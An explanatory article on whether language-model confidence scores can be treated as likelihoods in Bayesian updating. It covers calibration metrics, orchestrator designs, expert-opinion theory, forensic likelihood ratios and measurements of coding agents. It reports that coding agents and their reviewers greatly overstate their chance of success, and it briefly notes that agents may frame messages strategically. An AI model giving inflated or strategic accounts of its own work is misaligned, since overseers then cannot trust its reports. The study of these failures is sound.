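# Can language-model confidence serve as evidence in Bayesian updating?

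## What does it mean to treat a model's output as evidence?

Bayesian updating is a method for revising a probability when new information arrives. Software built from language models often has an orchestrator, the component that queries models and tools, keeps a running belief about the task and chooses the next action. The answers it receives conflict, some are wrong, and many include a number that expresses confidence. An orchestrator that follows Bayes' rule must determine how much each answer should change its belief, and the confidence number seems like a ready-made guide.

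Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs, submits a patch for a bug and says it is 90% likely to be correct. The full test suite is slow and expensive. The orchestrator can accept the patch, run the tests or ask for another attempt. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An agent that had seen only the task and the existing code put the chance of success at 72%. A second agent, following the work in progress, put it at 78%, and a reviewer of the finished patch put it at 92%. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still put it at 85%, but the patch failed. Reviewers were also overconfident on average. Over 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to large code repositories, reviewers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average,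 while 35% of the patches worked.

The orchestrator could adopt the agent's 90% as its own probability. To treat the 90% as evidence, it instead compares how often this agent writes "90%" about patches that turn out to work with how often it writes "90%" about patches that turn out to fail.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 35% chance is odds of 35 to 65. Write $Y=1$ if the patch works, $Y=0$ if it does not, and $z$ for whatever the agent reported. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

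$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=0\mid z)}=\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}\times\frac{P(z\mid Y=1)}{P(z\mid Y=0)}$$

The left side contains the posterior, the probability after the report. The first factor on the right contains the prior, the probability before the report. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this report is if the patch works than if it fails.

This example uses the 35% success rate as the prior and invented figures for the agent's reports. If the agent has reported 90% confidence in 60% of its working patches and 40% of its failing ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A report of 90% then raises the odds that a patch works from 0.54 to 0.81, and the probability from 35% to 45%. The report is weak evidence that the patch works, and the patch is still more likely to fail. For the posterior to reach 90%, the agent would have to report 90%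 confidence about 17 times as often for working patches as for failing ones.

The prior in this calculation is a base rate, the share of cases in some population in which the claim is true, and base rates for code vary widely. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, measured how often the first attempts of six models passed on nine coding benchmarks. The rates ran from 5%, for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the CodeContests problems, to 96%, for qwen3-coder on a set of small bug fixes. The posterior depends as much on this base rate as on the report's likelihood ratio, so a report with a ratio of 1.5 raises the first to 8% and the second to 97%.

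Many calculations use the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a report adds a positive amount to the log-odds if it is more likely under success, a negative amount if it is more likely under failure, and zero if it is equally likely under both. This puts a pass/fail test and a continuous uncertainty score on the same scale. It also shows when a report that sounds favourable provides no evidence. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* included a syntax checker among its automatic checks. On contest problems of medium difficulty, the checker's pass rates for correct and incorrect programs differed by half a percentage point or less for four of the six models. Modern models nearly always write code that parses, so "syntax passes" has a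 likelihood ratio of about one.

Adding up log-odds from several reports requires the reports to be conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is known, one report doesn't help predict another. Two reviewers who each supply a likelihood ratio of 3 raise a 35% prior to 83% if their reports are independent in this sense. If the second repeats the first, the posterior should be 62%, and Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that simple addition counts the shared information more than once. The four optimistic forecasts about the failed patch came from agents with the same underlying model as the agent that wrote it, so the forecasts are probably not conditionally independent.

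### Three kinds of confidence signal

An orchestrator can observe more than a stated percentage. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating confidence into 10 that use token probabilities, 13 that use the consistency of repeated answers, and 4 that prompt the model for a number.

Language models generate text in small units called tokens and assign a probability to each one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each give an answer a probability of 0.37, which is why researchers often use a per-token average instead. A variant called P(True) avoids long products. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a version in which the model receives the question and its own full response, then judges whether the response is true. The confidence is the probability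 of the token that stands for "True". The probability of an answer's tokens depends on its exact wording, so it can be a poor guide to whether the answer is true. A model with five good ways to phrase a correct answer spreads its probability over all five, but it can put nearly all of its probability on a falsehood if it has only one stock phrase for it.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out as text, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. It can be collected from any model, even when the vendor withholds token probabilities, but it is coarse. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) collected stated confidence from six models on three question sets, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 more often than any other value and was right in 85% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of all cases and was right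 in 79% of those cases. A model's most common value may be little more than a verbal habit, in which case the difference between 90 and 95 means less than it seems to.

Agreement among repeated samples can be measured without getting a number from the model. The orchestrator asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and records what share of the answers match the most common one. This misses any mistake that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 students each drew 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the majority answer of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least four fifths of its samples agreed. That model dates from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced it, so the 48% will not carry over, but newer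 models can still repeat the same wrong answer across samples.

Ding also used a smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, to compare agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 of those questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, respectively, but the error margins were too wide to tell which measure was best.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

Stated probabilities can fail separately on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. A score discriminates well if it separates correct from incorrect cases, whatever its numerical scale. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual measures, all of which need only a confidence score and a verdict on correctness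 for each case.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of cases. ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well a classifier separates cases of different classes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that answers "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture in a set where seven of ten pictures show cats. Its ECE is zero, even though its output does not distinguish the cat pictures from the others. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*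 (2025) adds that it shrinks as the sample grows, even if the model stays the same.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. It is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that any strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part reflects how well the forecasts separate the cases. The total score alone doesn't show which part is responsible for a poor result.

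AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With ties counted as half, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it does not measure calibration.

Three imaginary agents, each with a 35% success rate, show how far the measures can diverge.

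| What the agent reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% on every patch | 0 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every patch | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 95% on every working patch, 90% on every failing one | 0.57 or 0.60, depending on the bins | 0.53 | 1.0 |

The agent in the last row has the worst ECE of the three but is by far the most useful. Once the orchestrator has learned the pattern, it can conclude from a "95" that the patch is correct and from a "90" that it is not. The agent in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same report whether or not the patch is correct, so its reports have a likelihood ratio of exactly one. The second and third agents have the same Brier score, 0.53. More than half of the second agent's score comes from miscalibration and the rest from failure to separate correct patches from incorrect ones, while all of the third agent's score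 comes from miscalibration.

For an orchestrator that can learn what an agent's reports mean, poor discrimination is a more serious defect than poor calibration, because calibration can often be corrected simply. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers' ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 with Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. An increasing curve of this kind doesn't change how the patches are ranked, so it doesn't improve the reviewers' AUROC of 0.58, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

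### An orchestrator that keeps the belief

A proposal for building all this into a system comes from Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper whose 30 authors want Bayesian reasoning in the orchestrator and are content to leave the language models as black boxes. Their main example is a coding assistant with several agents: one writes code, another retrieves examples, a third scans for security problems and a fourth runs tests. The orchestrator keeps a belief about one thing, whether the current code passes all the tests, and revises it after each message:

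$$r_t(y)\;\propto\; r_{t-1}(y)\,p_i(z_t\mid y)^{\alpha_i}$$

Here $y$ is a possible outcome, 1 for code that passes every test and 0 for code that fails at least one. The subscript $t$ counts the calls the orchestrator has made, so $r_{t-1}(y)$ is its probability for outcome $y$ before the latest message and $r_t(y)$ is its probability afterwards; $r_0(y)$ is the prior. Agent $i$ is the one queried at call $t$, and $z_t$ is the message it returns, which might be a code snippet, a warning or a stated confidence. The observation model $p_i(z_t\mid y)$ is the probability that agent $i$ returns that message if the outcome is $y$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the orchestrator computes the right-hand side for $y=1$ and for $y=0$, then divides each by their sum so that the two probabilities add to one.

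The remaining term, $\alpha_i$, is the tempering exponent, a positive number that sets how strongly agent $i$'s messages count. At $\alpha_i=1$ the formula is ordinary Bayes. With the invented figures from before, the two products are 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 and 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26, and 0.21/0.47 gives 45% again. At $\alpha_i=0.5$ the same report raises the belief only from 35% to 40%. In log-odds the exponent multiplies the agent's contribution, so a value below one discounts a source that is noisy or repeats what others have already reported, though choosing that value is a separate problem.

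The formula doesn't require $z_t$ to be a probability, or even to be accurate. Papamarkou and colleagues compare the orchestrator to a filter that reads noisy sensors. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is still useful once its error is known. They cite the overconfidence that Kaddour's group found as a reason to treat an agent's stated chance of success as another noisy reading. The same update works for questions with more than two possible answers. If a service has gone down and the possible causes are a memory leak, a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) and a change in someone else's software, $y$ ranges over the three causes, and reports from agents that read logs or recent code changes shift the probability among them.

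The belief guides action, so another query is worth making only if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the query's cost. In the expensive setting of *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, a verified solution earns 100 units and a run of the full tests costs 90, so a test run breaks even at a belief of 0.9. An orchestrator that took the agent's 90% at face value would expect to break even. At 45%, the test run loses 45 units on average, and a cheaper check or a fresh attempt makes more sense. A fresh attempt produces a new patch, which needs its own belief. If $b$ is the belief that the old patch works, the belief that the new one works is $b(1-p_{10})+(1-b)p_{01}$, where $p_{10}$ is the measured chance that a revision breaks working code and $p_{01}$ is the chance that it repairs broken code.

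Papamarkou and colleagues give several reasons for applying Bayes' rule outside the language model rather than inside it. A model that was Bayesian on the inside would have to average its predictions over a probability distribution on its own parameters, which they consider computationally impractical without a major breakthrough. Their central reason is that a model's uncertainty about its next token differs from uncertainty about the question being decided. A model can be nearly certain of its next token when it is still unclear whether a patch will work, or undecided between two phrasings of a correct answer. They also point to evidence that language models do not revise their predictions as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested models in 2024 on data whose order should make no difference, and found that the predictions violated conditions any Bayesian forecaster would satisfy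 under standard assumptions. A belief about whether code passes its tests avoids these difficulties because it involves few unknowns, it concerns what the decision depends on, and it can eventually be checked against the test results.

The paper's appendix raises the objection that the scheme only relocates the problem, since someone must still specify how probable a page of free text is under success and under failure, and the messages vary with context and may even be framed strategically. The paper's answer is that the observation model can be learned from past tasks with known outcomes and recalibrated as new outcomes arrive. This is a fair answer for code, because tests supply many outcomes. It is weaker for the paper's other main example, a panel of agents that debates a scientific or policy question, where a verdict may come years later or never. The paper offers both examples as starting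 points for design and contains no experiment on either.

Papamarkou and colleagues also acknowledge that the update itself is an approximation, because multiplying one factor per message treats the agents' messages as conditionally independent given the outcome. Messages from the same agent share a prompt and an internal state, and different agents may share an architecture or training data, so their errors can coincide and make the posterior overconfident. For repeated calls to one agent, the researchers suggest an observation model that accounts for earlier exchanges, or an extra hidden variable for the errors its messages share. Either approach requires more labelled history than was needed to estimate the two frequencies, 60% and 40%, used for a single report.

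## Is a confidence score a likelihood?

Each of those two frequencies is the chance of a report given whether the patch works. For example, 60% of the patches that work come with a "90%". An agent that writes "80%" about a patch is instead giving the chance that the patch works, given the evidence it has. That is a posterior in Bayes' rule, and it already includes a base rate. An orchestrator that uses 0.8 as the likelihood under success and 0.2 as the likelihood under failure, then multiplies by its own prior, counts a base rate twice.

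Statisticians have the same problem with each other's results. In *A Bayesian wants everybody else to be non-Bayesian*, Gelman (2005) asks colleagues for only the likelihood from each source of data, because anyone who receives a posterior must first "divide away" the sender's prior. He compares this to a trial, where the judge wants to hear what each witness saw, not what they concluded.

### Dividing out the base rate

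Suppose a share $\pi$ of some population of past tasks succeeded, and the agent's reports are calibrated on that population, so that a share $q$ of the tasks on which it reported $q$ succeeded. Then $q$ is the correct posterior for a task from this population and $\pi$ is the correct prior. Bayes' rule in odds form links them through the likelihood ratio, and solving for the ratio gives

$$\mathrm{LR}(q)=\frac{q/(1-q)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

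The formula holds only if $q$ is calibrated on the population whose base rate is $\pi$. An agent can be calibrated on small bug fixes but badly miscalibrated on contest problems. If an agent isn't calibrated on any population, the formula still returns a number, but that number isn't a likelihood ratio.

If a model is calibrated on a set of tasks, a report of 80% confidence corresponds to posterior odds of 4 to 1. Dividing these by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio. Where 30% of tasks succeed, the prior odds are 3 to 7 and the likelihood ratio is 9.3. Where 70% succeed, the ratio is 1.7. The same report is therefore more than five times as strong as evidence in the first set of tasks as in the second. Treating 0.8 and 0.2 as likelihoods would wrongly give a ratio of 4 in both.

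| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of a calibrated "80%" | Correct posterior | Posterior if 0.8 and 0.2 are taken as likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.3 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Measured in log-odds, the error equals the log-odds of the base rate. It makes the orchestrator too doubtful when success is rare and too confident when success is common. The error is zero when the base rate is 50%, so a developer who tests the system on equal numbers of successes and failures will never notice it.

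For a single report about a task from the original population, this arithmetic just returns 0.8, so the orchestrator could have adopted that number directly. The conversion is useful when the prior differs from $\pi$. For example, if the agent whose "80%" has a ratio of 9.3 is moved to a repository where only 10% of patches work, the posterior is 51%. This assumes that only the proportion of working patches has changed, and that the agent still reports "80%" at the same rate for working patches and at the same rate for failing ones. If the new failures are also harder to spot, the ratio of 9.3 is too high.

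The conversion also matters when combining several reports. In an example from Dietrich's *Bayesian Group Belief* (2008), every member of a group gives a claim a probability of 70% after seeing separate evidence. If they all started at 50%, the group's probability should be above 70%. If they all started above 70%, each saw evidence against the claim, so the group's probability should be below 70%. For $n$ people who share a prior and whose evidence is conditionally independent, Dietrich derives a group belief proportional to the product of their posteriors, divided by the prior to the power $n-1$ so that the prior is counted once instead of $n$ times.

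If three conditionally independent reports each give 80% and the base rate is 70%, the rule gives a 92% probability of success. An orchestrator that treats the reported numbers as likelihoods gets 99.3%. If the base rate is 90%, the correct answer is 44%. Each report is then evidence against success because 80% is below the base rate, and three such reports make failure more likely than success.

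Papamarkou and colleagues build the division into their orchestrator. They fit a model $q_i(y\mid z)$ on past tasks, which turns agent $i$'s message into a probability for each outcome, and update the belief with $q_i(y\mid z)/p_0(y)$, where $p_0$ is the prior. This is the same conversion, written for one outcome at a time. However, they also use $p_0$ for the orchestrator's belief before any agent call, and the division has to use the base rate of the tasks on which $q_i$ was fitted. If 30% of those tasks succeeded, but other information gives the current task a 60% chance of success, dividing by 0.6 cancels the orchestrator's prior, and a report of 80% produces a posterior of 80% whatever that prior was. Dividing by 0.3 gives the correct 93%.

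### The number as data

Converting a confidence score into a likelihood requires the score to be calibrated, but measurements of coding agents have mostly found overconfidence. An orchestrator doesn't need calibrated scores if it treats each one as a sensor reading, like the reading from a thermometer that is five degrees off.

If an agent writes "99%" about every patch, its reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 because they never vary. With a base rate of 35%, however, the conversion formula would give each report a ratio of 184.

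Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, worked out this approach for human forecasters. They describe a meteorologist who says there is a two-thirds chance of rain on days when it in fact rains half the time. The forecasts are not worthless, they write; the listener just has to remember that this person's two-thirds means one-half. In what they call the external approach, an investigator with a prior $p(A)$ for an event $A$ hears a stated probability $q$ and computes

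$$p(A\mid q)\;\propto\;p(q\mid A)\,p(A)$$

Here $p(q\mid A)$ is the investigator's probability that the forecaster would state $q$ if the event were going to happen. It is an observation model for a person's statements.

In a worked example by Lindley and colleagues, the investigator expects the forecaster's stated log-odds to average $+1$ when the event is true and $-1$ when it is false, with a variance of 1.25 in both cases. Starting from a prior of 50%, the investigator should move to 0.92 after a stated probability of 0.82, and to 0.75 after a stated 0.67. Because this forecaster is too cautious, the investigator should end up more confident than the forecaster. Lindley and colleagues also use these figures for a separate calculation, which estimates what the forecaster really believes once the noise in putting a belief into numbers is removed. For the stated 0.82, this estimate is 0.80,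 which is lower than the stated figure, whereas the investigator's updated probability for the event is higher.

The same model can describe an overconfident coding agent. In an invented example, the agent's stated log-odds average 3 for working patches and 2 for failing ones (stated probabilities of about 95% and 88%), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If only 35% of patches work, the agent is far too confident. But a report of 95% has a likelihood ratio of 7.4 and raises the probability that the patch works from 35% to 80%, while a report of 88% has a ratio of 0.14 and lowers it to 7%. Any report below about 92% is evidence that the patch fails. The conversion formula would give the 88% report a ratio of 14 in the patch's favour.

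In the model of Lindley and colleagues, a stated number is correct as it stands only if the midpoint between the two averages equals the prior log-odds and the distance between them equals the variance. The researchers wrote that they knew of no simple interpretation of the variance requirement, but it does show that calibration is a special case. The overconfident agent fails both requirements by a wide margin, yet its reports still separate good patches from bad ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92.

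Calibration isn't sufficient for useful evidence either. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes a useless forecaster who only repeats the listener's prior, like the calibrated agent that reported 35% on every patch. At the other extreme is a forecaster who says only 0 or 1 and is always right. For any given event, every calibrated forecaster's average forecast equals the prior, so calibrated forecasters differ only in how far their forecasts spread around it. DeGroot calls forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if one could imitate B's forecasts by adding random noise to A's. Anyone who can hear only one of the two should then choose A, whatever decision they face. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, because neither forecaster is a noisy version of the other.

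DeGroot defines an expert as someone whose probability the listener would adopt without change. This definition runs into difficulty with two advisers, because after hearing one, the listener would no longer adopt the other's number unchanged. DeGroot gives an example with two calibrated forecasters who only ever say 25% or 75%. Either forecast alone leaves the event uncertain, but the two together determine whether it happens. This is possible if, for example, the event happens exactly when the forecasts agree, and out of 16 cases both are at 25% in one, both are at 75% in nine, and they disagree in six, with each forecaster giving the higher number in three. Two reports of 25% then make the event certain. An orchestrator that knows only that each agent is calibrated on its own can therefore infer very little from a pair of reports.

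### Who supplies the likelihood?

The theory behind this began with decision analysts who wanted to use expert advice consistently. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, Morris (1974) presented what he described as the first theory of the subject wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. In this theory, the decision maker treats the expert's opinion as an observation and interprets it using his or her own probabilities. Morris's 1977 paper, *Combining Expert Judgments*, gives a result that looks much simpler to apply. If a calibrated expert gives a probability distribution for a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply it by his or her own prior distribution and normalize the product.

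For a yes-or-no claim, that multiplication is the mistake from the table above. The multiplication gives the right answer if the expert's distribution has the shape of a likelihood, as it does when the expert started from a flat prior. A surveyor's estimate of a distance may come close to meeting this condition, since the instrument supplies nearly all the information. An agent's estimate of whether a patch works usually doesn't, unless the agent started at 50%.

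In 1986, Lindley and Clemen each replied to the axioms Morris had used to defend his multiplicative rule. Lindley argued in *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* that one axiom was unsatisfactory and brought the discrete and continuous cases into conflict. Clemen objected in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* that the rule gives decision makers no way to express how their own assessments depend on the expert's. Morris had hoped to spare decision makers the work of specifying a complicated likelihood, but Clemen replied that calibrating the expert properly requires the same work.

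Clemen's point also applies to agents. An orchestrator may set its prior from the description of a bug, and the coding agent reads the same description before it states a confidence. Even after the orchestrator divides out the general base rate, the description counts twice, once in the prior and once in the agent's stated confidence. The orchestrator needs the likelihood ratio among tasks with similar descriptions, which is harder to estimate.

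A simpler option is to average the probabilities, with larger weights for better experts. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the methods then available but could give no definite guidance on choosing or interpreting these weights. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed that an average follows from Bayes' theorem under narrow conditions, when the decision maker has specified only the mean of the experts' reports and wants the formula to satisfy a consistency condition. For conditionally independent experts, Genest and Schervish derived a product formula instead. An average of three 80% reports is always 80%, while the product formula can give 99.7% or 44%, depending on the base rate.

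Dietrich finds it elegant but impractical to treat opinions as data, because it isn't clear where the likelihoods would come from. Agreeing on how probable each member's opinion was under each hypothesis might be harder for a committee than the problem it set out to solve. This objection is strong for a panel of human experts who meet once, but weaker for a coding agent, which can attempt thousands of tasks with known outcomes and leave a record of every report.

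### How forensic scientists convert scores

Forensic scientists routinely have to make this conversion. Software that compares two voices, faces or texts produces a similarity score, and a court needs to know how strongly the score supports the claim that both come from the same source. Vergeer (2026) explains in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* that the forensic expert usually provides a likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury provides the prior from the circumstances of the case. An expert who reported "80% likely to be the same speaker" would have to assume a prior, which is the court's job.

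The software's score doesn't have to be a probability. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) compares two ways to convert a score into a likelihood ratio. The first fits one distribution to the scores of pairs known to share a source and another to the scores of pairs known to have different sources, then divides the first curve's height at the observed score by the second's. The other is logistic regression, which fits a straight line $y=\alpha+\beta x$ from score $x$ to log-odds $y$. In simulations where the true ratios were known, logistic regression appeared appropriate for scores that reflected both how similar two samples were and how typical they were of the population.

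The regression needs a correction for the base rate, because logistic regression produces posterior log-odds for the mixture of cases it was trained on. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) states that this output corresponds to a log likelihood ratio only under equal class priors, so each class must have the same total weight in the fit. For a coding agent with a 35% success rate, each working patch must count 1.86 times as heavily as each failing one. Alternatively, the orchestrator can fit the raw data and subtract the log-odds of 35% from every output. Without either correction, every likelihood ratio comes out too small by a factor of 1.86.

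A single score leaves out much of the original material, and some forensic scientists have argued that likelihood ratios based on scores are misleading and that courts shouldn't use them. Score-based ratios tend to be closer to 1 than ratios computed from the full measurements. Vergeer answers that all the types of system he compares improve on the prior alone, as long as the ratios are well calibrated and the prior accounts for the right information. A fuller analysis does better but needs more data. The same trade-off applies to an agent's message. The likelihood ratio for "the agent wrote 90%" ignores the patch, the explanation and the commands the agent ran, but it is a correct ratio for the stated confidence, which is the part the orchestrator kept.

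A likelihood ratio can itself be well or badly calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, an output of 10 is ten times as common for pairs with the same source as for pairs with different sources. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) points out that without calibration, a likelihood ratio loses its meaning as the weight of evidence. If the ratios are calibrated, one system can serve users with different priors and different consequences of error, since each can work out a decision threshold from those consequences. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), NIST, the US standards agency, first asked for likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions in its 2012 speaker-recognition evaluation.

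Researchers in the field often grade such systems with the log likelihood ratio cost, written $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define it as

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}}=\frac12\left[\frac1{N_1}\sum_{i}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac1{\mathrm{LR}_i}\right)+\frac1{N_2}\sum_{j}\log_2\!\left(1+\mathrm{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

The left sum covers the $N_1$ test cases in which the claim is true, and the right sum covers the $N_2$ cases in which it is false. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always outputs a ratio of 1 scores 1. Stronger misleading ratios are penalized more, so a ratio of 100 for a false claim adds far more to the score than a ratio of 2. Because the formula averages the two groups separately, the proportion of true cases in the test set does not directly affect the score, unlike with the Brier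 score.

Analysts can also split the cost into discrimination and calibration. They use the test outcomes to find the ratios that give the lowest cost while keeping the scores in the same order. That lowest cost measures imperfect discrimination, and the rest of the original cost measures poor calibration. The agent that writes "99%" about everything has a cost of 3.3 if the orchestrator reads each report as a ratio of 99, which is much worse than having no agent. Of this, 1 comes from the lack of any discrimination and 2.3 from the misreading, which the orchestrator can remove by using the correct ratio of 1. The agent that wrote "90%" for 60% of working patches and 40% of failing ones has a cost of 0.97 even with the correct ratios, assuming the orchestrator records only whether it wrote "90%" or something else.

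It is unclear what counts as a good value. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, 80 of which reported the measure. The values for speaker recognition ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. One value for face comparison was 1.66, which is worse than that of an uninformative system. The differences may reflect the datasets more than the methods, and the researchers ask for shared public test sets. They also warn that test data should resemble real casework and that small samples make the measure unreliable. Both warnings apply to logs of coding agents.

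### A posterior in the likelihood's place

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes a system for financial risk management that takes the shortcut these conversions are meant to avoid. It tracks which of four conditions the stock market is in: "risk-on", "neutral", "risk-off" or "crisis". Each day a language model receives the latest evidence and returns a probability for each condition. The system first adjusts yesterday's belief for the chance that the market has moved from one condition to another, which gives a prior $\tilde b_t(s)$ for each condition $s$. It then updates with

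$$b_t(s)\;\propto\;\tilde b_t(s)\,q_t(s)^{\eta}$$

where $q_t(s)$ is the model's probability for condition $s$ and $\eta$ is a tempering exponent between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule calls for the probability of the day's evidence under condition $s$ in the place of $q_t(s)$. Dixon is open about the substitution. The true likelihood of a mixture of prices, documents and commentary is rarely known, so the model's probability vector replaces it. But Dixon defines that vector as the model's assessment of each condition after seeing the evidence, which makes it a posterior.

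With $\eta=1$, the update is valid if $q_t(s)$ is proportional to the likelihood, which is the case when the vector is a correct posterior computed from equal prior probabilities for the four conditions. The day's evidence must also be conditionally independent of the evidence already included in the prior. A developer might try to get equal prior probabilities by instructing the model to assume equal base rates, or could instead divide each $q_t(s)$ by the base rate implicit in the model's answers, as in the orchestrator of Papamarkou and colleagues.

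Some market conditions are much more common than others. In Dixon's case study, which uses share prices from 2021 to 2025, the filtered belief in "neutral" averaged 75% and "neutral" was the leading condition 84% of the time. "Crisis" averaged 7%. Suppose these averages were the true base rates, and that the evidence on some day was uninformative. A well-calibrated model would return the base rates. If the system's prior also equalled them, the belief should not change. With $\eta=1$, the update instead raises "neutral" from 75% to 96% and cuts "crisis" from 7% to under 1%. With $\eta=0.5$, the figures are 90% and 2%. Tempering reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and underestimating the chance of a crisis is dangerous in a system meant to warn of trouble. The filter also carries each day's belief into the next, so it can count the same base rate repeatedly, offset only by its adjustment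 for changes in the market.

The case study starts the filter at 25% for each condition. This sets the system's belief on the first day but doesn't change the base rate built into the language model's answers, so the problem remains.

Dixon defends the update by proving that its result is the unique belief that best balances closeness to the prior against agreement with the model's vector, under a particular measure of each. The proof works for any vector of positive numbers, so it can't show that the model's vector is a likelihood. It describes a compromise between two opinions. The weighted geometric average, a standard way to make such a compromise, would raise the prior to the power $1-\eta$, so that combining two identical opinions returns the same opinion. Dixon's formula leaves the prior's exponent at 1, which makes the result more extreme than either opinion when the two are identical.

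Dixon describes the filter as Bayesian only given the chosen conditions, transition probabilities, tempering and "evidence transformation". The difficulty lies in the last of these, and the case study doesn't establish how much it matters in practice. Its table of parameters gives neither $\eta$ nor the transition probabilities. The results cover portfolio returns, the spread of the beliefs and how fast they changed, but not the Brier score that the paper proposes as its test of calibration. The only labels available for that test came from applying rules of thumb to market behaviour before and after each date, and Dixon does not treat them as the truth about the economy.

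## How well does model confidence track success?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. That result was about factual recall, and Kaddour and colleagues set out to extend it to coding agents. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. More recent measurements vary widely with the task and the model.

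### Forecasts by coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues gave their 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks to Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. A typical task required changing about 107 lines of code across four files. Other agents, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. One kind made its estimate before the work began, from the task and the existing code. A second followed the work and gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. A third reviewed the finished patch, with either a standard prompt or an instruction to look for bugs. All of these agents had read-only access, so they couldn't see the test results.

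| Model | Patches that worked | Average forecast, standard review | AUROC before the work | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every model was far too optimistic. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others. The AUROC values are low, and they are imprecise because each model produced only 22 to 35 working patches. Claude's 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 for its forecasts before starting work and from 0.42 to 0.67 for its standard reviews.

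All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than when reviewing the finished patch, although the reviewers had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the first agent gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the right internal setting without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

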